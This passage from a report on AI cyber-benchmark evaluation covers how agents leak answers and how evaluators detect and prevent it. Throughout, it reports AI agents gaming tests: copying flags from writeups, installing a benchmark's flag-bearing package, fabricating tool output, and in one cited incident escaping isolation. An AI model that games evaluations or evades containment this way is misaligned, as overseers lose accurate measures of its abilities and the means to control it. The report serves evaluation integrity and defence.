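When Kouremetis and colleagues gave agents web tools and no instruction against cheating, 78 of the 210 successful runs involved cheating. Across those 210 runs, a reviewer with the same error rates would correctly flag about 70 runs and wrongly flag about 7, so about 91% of its alerts would be correct.

If two reviewer models made mistakes independently, requiring them to agree would reduce the 50 false alerts in the first example to two or three. The reduction would probably be smaller, because a confusing transcript is likely to mislead both.

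Checking alerts won't find the contaminated run that raised none. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the runs without alerts, but a sample is unlikely to include leaks this rare. A random sample of 50 of the 951 transcripts would have about a 5% chance of including the missed one. Planting leaks in clean transcripts is a better way to estimate how many leaks a reviewer misses.

### Tracing where the answer came from

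An agent may search for a writeup without using one, so the evaluator can apply a provenance test to find out whether a leak contributed to a solve. The test checks whether the flag appeared in retrieved text before the agent derived it.

The evaluator finds where the flag first appears in the transcript and checks where that text came from. If it came from a web page or a knowledge base, the agent looked up the answer. In the run where Claude Opus 4.8 compared file hashes, the flag was in the organisers' solution script, which the agent opened at message 49. It had already spent dozens of messages reverse-engineering the program without recovering the flag.

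If the flag came from the target or from the agent's own calculation, the evaluator should also check the source of whatever made the attack work. On a Cybench challenge called "diffecient", Qwen 3.6 Plus needed two different inputs with the same hash. It failed to compute such a pair, opened a writeup at message 231 and used the pair it found there. The attack worked, and the server returned the flag at message 238.

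The same reasoning applies to the short note in the Night Ferry example. The agent bought one ticket and correctly predicted the next. One ticket isn't enough to work out the two hidden constants, 17 and 43, so the agent almost certainly got them from somewhere else, and both numbers appear in the retrieved note in the log.

The test is less conclusive when a leak supplies an idea without any unusual values. In another Cybench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent over 200 messages trying to get past a web filter, then learned from a writeup that an extra slash in the address would bypass the filter. A player could think of that unaided, so the main evidence of leakage is that the agent tried it only after reading the writeup.

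### Correct flags with no visible source

Sometimes a correct flag appears in the agent's own message, and nothing earlier in the transcript could have produced it. Guessing a long flag is very unlikely to succeed. The model may have memorised the flag in training, or the agent may have read it in text missing from the log, such as a search preview or a tool result that the software shortened before saving. The transcript looks the same in both cases.

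According to Peng and colleagues, researchers working with GOAD, a simulated company network, look for actions that don't follow from what the agent has observed and treat them as a sign of memorization. Such actions could equally come from retrieved text that nobody logged.

Rerunning the task without a network or knowledge base can help show whether the flag came from retrieval. If the agent produces the flag again, it didn't need retrieval, which leaves memory or a copy of the flag in the test environment as possible sources. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a model may recall something on one attempt and not on the next.

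Schaeffer and colleagues found that recall can be fragile in small models trained on many copies of a mathematics test. They raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0 to 1. This cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for those with little contamination. Long solutions were also harder to recall than short ones, so a model might remember a flag without remembering how to get it.

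Agents sometimes invent tool output, which makes a flag's source even harder to trace. Peng and colleagues describe a behaviour reported with the EnIGMA agent, called "soliloquizing", in which the model writes a thought, a command and an imaginary result in a single response, without waiting for the command to run. The result can include file contents or even a flag. This happened mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and affected 38.4% of its runs on InterCode-CTF. Peng and colleagues also cite a solution leakage rate of 14.1%, which they think may be due to the benchmark's age.

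A reviewer who reads only the model's messages could mistake an imaginary result for a real derivation, so the provenance test should rely on the output that the software recorded when it ran each command. If a correct flag appears only in an imaginary result, and the agent had no earlier chance to read it, memorisation is the most likely explanation.

### Judges that grade the whole attempt

Some language-model judges grade how well an agent worked, and evaluators might also use them to look for leaks. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, describe CTFJudge, which summarises an expert's writeup and the agent's transcript and then compares the two. It scores the agent on six factors: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of the initial search for information, method of attack, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The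 overall score is a weighted average of the factor scores F₁ to F₆:

score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆

The weights add up to 1, and in the experiments they were all equal.

A low score on a solved challenge might be a reason to read the transcript, because an agent that copied the flag would have skipped most of the expert's steps. But an agent can also score low without copying the flag. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of 50 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Flash had the lower overall score, which the team attributes to its less systematic work.

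A high score doesn't rule out a leak either. An agent following a leaked writeup would take nearly the same steps as the expert and waste little time, so it could score very well. In the Night Ferry example, an agent that bought one ticket instead of three would look efficient.

The DeepRed judge that Al-Kaswan and colleagues built would have similar trouble. It awards checkpoints regardless of the tools the agent used, and it reads a summary of the run, which could leave out that the agent found a writeup.

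A judge is more likely to help if its instructions are specifically about contamination. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can build their own system for handling many similar tasks. A judge model checked all 60 runs for signs that the agent had obtained the test's answers or a model trained on them. It had to give evidence for every verdict and could return "NEEDS REVIEW" to refer a run to a person. A security evaluator could give a judge similar instructions about flags and writeups, along with the source log and the results of the provenance test.

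## How to prevent leakage and report what was controlled

An evaluator who finds a leak in a transcript has to repeat the run or exclude it. Keeping answers away from the agent avoids this, but every method misses some leaks, and most also remove material the agent could fairly have used.

### Leaving documents out of a knowledge base

The builder of a fixed knowledge base can exclude documents by task, by competition or by date. Excluding by task means deleting only the writeups of the test challenges. This keeps more of the useful material than the other two methods, but it takes the most work and misses writeups that don't name their challenge.

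It makes sense to apply both a task rule and the competition rule that Shao and colleagues used for CRAKEN, because each can catch writeups that the other misses. For example, the competition rule can catch a writeup that misspells the challenge's name, and a task rule can catch one that never mentions CSAW. Neither rule catches a challenge reused under a new name.

A date rule needs no names. The simplest version is to freeze the store and test only on challenges released afterwards. This is very clean, but it requires new challenges. For old challenges, the retriever can apply a separate cutoff to each task. For a challenge from the 2019 CSAW finals, it would return only documents published before that contest began, which is roughly what the players could have read.

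Giving each task its own cutoff date makes results harder to compare, because a 2017 task gets a much smaller document store than a 2023 task. If the solve rate rises with task year, the larger store may be the reason. Page dates can also be misleading. Moving a blog to a new host may reset the date on every post, and an author can add a solution to a page after it was first published. The cutoff also doesn't exclude writeups of older, nearly identical tasks.

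### Blocking sites and filtering by date

Evaluators cannot delete every writeup on the open web, so they filter what the search tool returns. Han and colleagues tried a blocklist and a date cutoff in their quiz experiments with Perplexity's agents.

A blocklist stops only the copies the evaluator knows about. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, they removed the leaks they had found, but blogs, mirror sites and research papers that print sample questions stayed accessible. Since overall scores fell only a little, they conclude that much of the useful evidence, and perhaps more leaked answers, came from other sites. Their experiment can't separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of leaked answers.

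Blocking GitHub would block access to many CTF writeups, but not those on personal blogs. It would also prevent the agent from downloading source code and tools that it has good reason to use.

A date filter doesn't require a list of sites, but it can let through pages with no recorded date. The answer may also be older than the benchmark, since question writers often work from material that is already online.

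A cutoff at the benchmark's release would be nearly useless on NYU CTF Bench, because many writeups of its challenges were published before the benchmark. The evaluator would need to set the cutoff at the start of each contest instead.

Another option is to filter search results by content. *Beyond Success Rate* did this for BOTS v1, a test of defensive skills in which an agent searches a company's security logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Splunk, a maker of log-analysis software, published the logs, questions and answers in 2017. The agent could make five web searches per question, and a keyword filter removed writeups and solutions from the results.

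The filter could not remove what the models already knew. With only the questions and no tools or logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. If the questions were easy to guess, the models should have scored more alike, so memorised answers are a likely cause. The paper notes, however, that the test can't show how the models came to know the answers.

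Han and colleagues recommend layering several imperfect filters so that one catches what another misses. A CTF evaluator could combine a blocklist, a date cutoff for each contest, and a text search for the challenge's name and flag. Each layer will also remove some legitimate pages, and these losses add up.

The team also asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face to be removed or restricted. That protects later tests but may prevent others from reproducing the team's results.

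### Cutting off the network

CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. It now runs its coding tests fully offline. In its cyber tests, agents can install packages and reach a short list of approved sites. An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because it blocks new blogs by default.

Package installers can also leak answers. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI saw o3 install a newer version of a library to read the repaired code. Lee and colleagues caught an agent installing NYU CTF Bench's own Python package, which includes the flags, and it could still have done so under CAISI's new cyber policy. A local mirror that holds only approved packages at fixed versions would prevent both, although someone has to predict which packages the agents will need. CAISI plans to keep monitoring which sites agents try to reach, partly to check that its limits don't hinder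 legitimate work.

Cutting network access doesn't remove answers that are already on the test machine, so the evaluator also has to delete leftover solution files, clean the configuration files and trim the history of code repositories. The evaluator has to separately turn off any search tool that runs on the model company's servers, because a firewall around the test machine doesn't block it.

Isolation can also fail, as the July 2026 incident showed. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend recording network traffic from outside the test environment, where an agent that escapes can't easily alter the record.

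Isolation can conflict with an evaluation's purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, because it wants to learn what they could do if misused. An offline test could underestimate that. Open access adds the work of checking results afterwards, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

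### Writing rules and enforcing them

CAISI also rewrote its instructions to agents. Its old CVE-Bench prompt barred them from looking up any further details of the vulnerability. The new one explicitly lets them download the target's source code. A second rule tells the agent that it will fail if it causes the required damage without using the specified vulnerability. CAISI puts these rules in labelled blocks, keeps hints out of them, and includes only rules it intends to enforce. The clearer wording reduced false alerts from its transcript reviewer.

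Rules alone don't stop agents from cheating. In AISI's cyber tests, every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, and searching the internet for solutions was a common method. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction as a control, because it works only if the system being tested follows it.

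CAISI suggests discarding runs that break the rules if violations are rare, and having the grader automatically mark them as failures if violations are common. The choice affects the score. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 100 runs and solves 36 of the other 90. Discarding the ten gives a solve rate of 40%, and failing them gives 36%. If the agent would have solved zero to four of the ten without cheating, its true rate is between those figures, so an evaluator would do well to report both.

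### Searching a frozen corpus

An evaluator can also replace the live web with a fixed collection of pages, or corpus, that every agent searches. The best-developed example, *BrowseComp-Plus* by Chen, Ma and colleagues, comes from outside security. It provides a corpus for BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions designed to require long and inventive web searches.

They gave OpenAI's o3 each question together with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 failed to do this, and another 137 because they couldn't download some of the pages. Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions, marking the passage that justified each clue and searching for at least 20 minutes before giving up on missing evidence. After this check, 830 questions remained.

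To make the search difficult, the team also needed pages that looked relevant but didn't help. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents.

The corpus contains enough evidence to answer the questions. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of them when given the supporting documents directly. Without any documents, most models scored below 5%, but o3 scored 20% and GPT-5 scored 26%. Chen and colleagues suspect that those two had seen BrowseComp in training, which a frozen corpus can't prevent.

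GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a simple keyword retriever and 70.1% with a strong embedding model, compared with 59.9% using live Google Search. Two teams searching the same frozen corpus with different retrievers could therefore get very different scores, so they need to report the retriever as well as the corpus.

BrowseComp-Plus includes documents that contain the answer, because finding them is the task. A CTF evaluator would instead label such documents so they could be removed, and would keep tutorials and writeups of other challenges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have missed some relevant documents. A missed document slightly distorts their measure of retrieval, but in a CTF corpus it could leave a leaked solution for the agent to find.

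The labelling took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes for each question the students checked. At that rate, 200 CTF tasks would take about 80 hours, and probably more, since recognising a disguised solution requires some hacking skill. A frozen corpus also goes out of date. This one has only text, so it leaves out interactive pages and much else an agent would find on the web.

Much larger frozen corpora exist. *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on a version of BrowseComp-Plus that uses ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents assembled independently of the benchmark. That is closer to the real web, but too large to inspect by hand. A security benchmark with a corpus of that size would have to rely on automated searches for leaked solutions, which can miss some.

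### Changing the flag or the task

If the flag is replaced, an agent that copies the published one will fail. Replacing it is easy when the flag is a text file on a server, but takes more work when it is part of the puzzle, for example inside an encrypted file, because the organisers' files must also change.

New flags would have defeated most of the cheating in Lee and colleagues' web search experiment, where 63 of 71 attempts copied a flag. But the agents might then have gone back to the same pages for the method, so new flags would probably have reduced cheating by less than that proportion.

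Replacing a flag also helps evaluators detect leakage. If an agent submits the old flag, it must have come from a published solution or from the model's memory, because the target no longer contains it. Angulo and colleagues similarly suggest planting markers in an answer key so that evaluators can tell later if an agent retrieved it.

An agent that follows a writeup will still succeed if only the flag changes, so the evaluator has to change the task itself. In Night Ferry, the invented ticket challenge, each number is (17 × the previous number + 43) mod 101, and the 17 and 43 are secret. The table shows how much of an old writeup would still work after three changes.

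| Version | Old flag | Old constants | Old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Works | Work | Works |
| New flag | Fails | Work | Works |
| New flag and new constants | Fails | Fail | Works |
| New flag, new constants and a secret modulus | Fails | Fail | Incomplete |

If the new constants are 29 and 5, the ticket after number 33 is 53, the remainder when 29 × 33 + 5 = 962 is divided by 101. An agent that uses the leaked formula predicts 99 and fails, while one that learned the method from the writeup buys three tickets and works out the new constants. If the modulus is secret too, the agent must also find 101, and the old writeup doesn't explain how.

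The last version is also harder, so a lower score on it doesn't prove that the agent relied on a leak. Angulo and colleagues accept only changes that preserve the skill being tested, which would allow new constants but not a secret modulus. Even with new constants, a lower score is evidence of contamination but doesn't prove it. Angulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on new word problems but often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers, which suggests the models had learned a template instead of the reasoning.

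A program can generate new constants for every run, and publishing that program lets other teams make fresh versions. Publishing the program can also help agents cheat, as ExploitGym's published code did, so the program should derive its flags from a random value that the evaluator keeps secret.

This approach suits invented puzzles better than real software. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a particular known flaw, so changing the flaw would change what the benchmark tests.

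### Keeping tasks private

If nobody outside the evaluation team has seen a challenge, there is no writeup to find. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. Keeping tasks private doesn't fix a faulty grader, and agents still passed some tasks in this version without exploiting the intended flaw. When a private task is built on a real vulnerability, a public advisory may still describe the flaw.

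Private tasks can leak when they are used. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send the task to the company that runs it. An agent with web access may also paste parts of the task into a search engine. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their web interfaces. Han and colleagues point out that publishing transcripts can also spread the questions.

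If evaluators withhold everything, outsiders cannot check the result. CAISI proposes that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private for later tests.

### Testing in live competitions

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion, a system that enters agents in competitions still in progress, because organisers and players have a strong interest in keeping solutions secret until a contest ends.

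Entering several agents in a contest is awkward. If each agent had its own account, the evaluation would fill the scoreboard with extra teams. If they shared one, the first agent to solve a challenge would use up the others' chance to attempt it. CTFusion gives them a single account and places a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agents and the contest:

1. An agent requests a challenge. CTFusion downloads the files from the contest once and gives every agent a copy.
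2. The agent works in its own isolated container and sends a possible flag to the proxy.
3. If no agent has solved the challenge yet, the contest's server judges the flag. When a flag is correct, the shared team gets the points and the proxy stores the flag.
4. If another agent submits a flag for the same challenge later, the proxy checks it against the stored one and doesn't contact the contest.
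5. The proxy tells only the agent that submitted the flag whether it was right. The other agents still see the challenge as unsolved.

A control panel also assigns the challenges and gives the agents comparable computing resources. The contest records at most one solve per challenge, however many agents succeed. Before the first solve, the proxy has nothing to compare a flag with, so wrong guesses presumably reach the live server.

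The shared team gets credit for every challenge that any of its agents solves, so it can rank higher than the best agent would alone. Lee and colleagues report a negligible effect on the contests they entered in 2025, when the agents solved very few challenges. Agents are much better now, and a shared team could take a high place from human players.

A live contest has other drawbacks as a test. It ends after a fixed time, and Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. A model released a month later would have to be tested in a different contest with different challenges. The five contests in the study had between 16 and 55 challenges each, of uncertain difficulty.

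The choice of contests was also narrow. Of the 192 online competitions that CTFtime listed between January and August 2025, only 45 were known to use CTFd, the contest software that CTFusion works with. The team chose five of these that were international, covered a range of categories and let programs connect. It did not include contests held in person or in the attack-and-defence format.

The challenges also lose their advantage once players publish writeups, which may be within hours of the competition ending. An agent can then look up the solutions, as it can for any older benchmark, so a team that saves the challenges for later tests will need the other precautions again.

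Lee and colleagues recommend prioritizing live contests and using fixed benchmarks as secondary evidence. This works well for testing whether an agent can solve puzzles that nobody has explained, but less well for tracking progress over several years, because models from different years can't compete in the same event.

### The disclosure form

Readers can't judge a score unless they know which of these measures the evaluator used. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading their published transcripts. It now recommends that benchmark developers specify what agents may access and which rules the prompt should include.

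Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields to accompany each published score:

- **Strata** are the groups of tasks behind the average, such as cryptography and web challenges. The entry gives the number of tasks, the score and a confidence interval for each group.
- **Elicitation budget** describes how hard the evaluator tried to get a good result. It names the agent software and its version, the spending limit, the number of attempts, and how the attempts combine into one score.
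- **Contamination controls** has a separate entry for each of the paper's five types of contamination.
- **Regeneration** states whether others can generate fresh versions of the test or have only a fixed set of tasks.

The evaluator marks each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. "Unknown" is a valid answer because no outsider can check the training data of a closed model, and requiring certainty would penalise honest evaluators. An evaluator who marks "unknown" should add whether the information is impossible to verify, known but confidential, or unchecked. Failing to check is hard to justify for acquired contamination, where an agent finds answers during the test, because evaluators have their own transcripts.

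Acquired contamination counts as controlled only if the evaluator has addressed every way the agent could get answers: finding them in the test environment, finding them online, or escaping isolation. Since nothing reliably prevents an escape, the evaluator has to show that someone monitored the isolation boundary.

This rule is strict enough that the paper's own example doesn't meet it. A sample record for a genetics test lists acquired contamination as controlled. The network was off and the transcripts were reviewed, but the boundary was not monitored, so Angulo and colleagues point out that the entry should be "unknown" under their rule.

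The form records evaluators' claims but can't prove them true. The team's software flags weak entries, such as "controlled" with no supporting evidence, but an evaluator could still invent the evidence. Nobody has studied how well evaluators fill in the form or how well readers understand it.

### What the audit of 41 documents found

To see how much evaluators already disclose, Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers code 41 documents: 12 system cards (AI companies' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party evaluations. The readers took the first capability score in each document and looked for eight items, the five types of contamination and the other three fields. They coded each item as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. One of the paper's authors then settled the disagreements. After exclusions, 38 documents remained.

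Of these, 39% fully reported results by group, 13% the elicitation budget and 11% the regeneration status. Only 5% fully reported controls on direct contamination, where the test is in the training data. The figure for acquired contamination was also 5%, but that is one of the 21 documents in which the agent could reach outside information. No document covered all five types, and no system card fully reported any item. System cards often cover dozens of tests, which leaves little room for details of each.

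These percentages are rough because the readers often disagreed. Chance-corrected agreement on individual items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The share of documents that fully reported controls on acquired contamination could be from 0% to 45%, depending on how the disagreements are resolved.

The paper also gives a combined figure of 0.46, which looks better than any single item. The standard correction for chance is

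κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers' observed agreement, with partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.759 over the eight items. Agreement expected by chance averaged 0.693, which gives κ ≈ 0.21. Pooling the items raises κ to 0.46 without changing observed agreement. Chance agreement drops to 0.554 because some items are nearly always absent and others are often present.

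Some of the low κ values overstate how much the readers disagreed. For derivative contamination, where the material behind a test is in the training data, κ was 0.00 even though the readers gave the same code 79% of the time. They nearly always coded it as absent, so chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. For results by group and for acquired contamination, agreement was poor even on a measure that allows for one code being much more common.

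When one reader coded five documents twice, agreement between the two attempts was 0.84, so that reader at least was fairly consistent. Angulo and colleagues mostly blame the coding rules and have since written more explicit ones, which remain untested.

### An entry for an agent with a writeup store

Suppose a team adds a store of writeups to an agent and tests it on the 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench. The table shows how the team might complete the form. It also shows what a reader could enter for CRAKEN's best result, 22% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the main text of the paper by Shao and colleagues.

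| Field | Invented agent | CRAKEN |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Six categories, with number of tasks, score and interval for each | Six categories with scores, no intervals |
| Elicitation budget | Exact versions of agent and model, $3 per attempt, three attempts, one success is enough | Named agent with public code, exact model version, $3 limit; number of attempts not stated |
| Direct | Unknown: flags are public, training data is closed | Same |
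| Derivative | Not controlled: contest writeups are public | Same |
| Temporal | Not controlled: challenges are older than the model | Same |
| Distributional | Not controlled: no altered versions | Same |
| Acquired | Controlled: see below | Unknown |
| Regeneration | Fixed tasks, no generator | Same |

The missing confidence intervals matter because some of the groups are small. CRAKEN solved four of the 15 forensics challenges (26.7%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52%. It solved 14 of the 51 reverse engineering challenges, with an interval of about 17% to 41%. The group sizes also need checking, because the text lists 53 cryptography and 38 binary exploitation challenges, but the percentages for this result fit 52 and 39.

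For the invented agent, the note on acquired contamination might read: "We excluded writeups by challenge and by competition, and a person read the five closest matches to each task. We removed solution files from the test machines. Agents could reach only a local mirror of approved packages. A separate machine recorded network traffic, and we found no other connections. We reviewed all transcripts for leaks." A reader could still doubt any of these claims but would know what to ask about.

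CRAKEN's entry has to be "unknown". Shao and colleagues report one relevant precaution, excluding CSAW writeups. They don't state in the main text whether agents could reach the internet, or whether anyone checked the transcripts for leaks or monitored the boundary. They could probably fill some of these gaps from their own records.

CRAKEN could get "unknown" on the form but the top code in the audit. Under the audit's coding rules, acquired contamination counts as fully reported if a document describes any one precaution, and a coder could reasonably accept the CSAW exclusion as cleaning the test environment.
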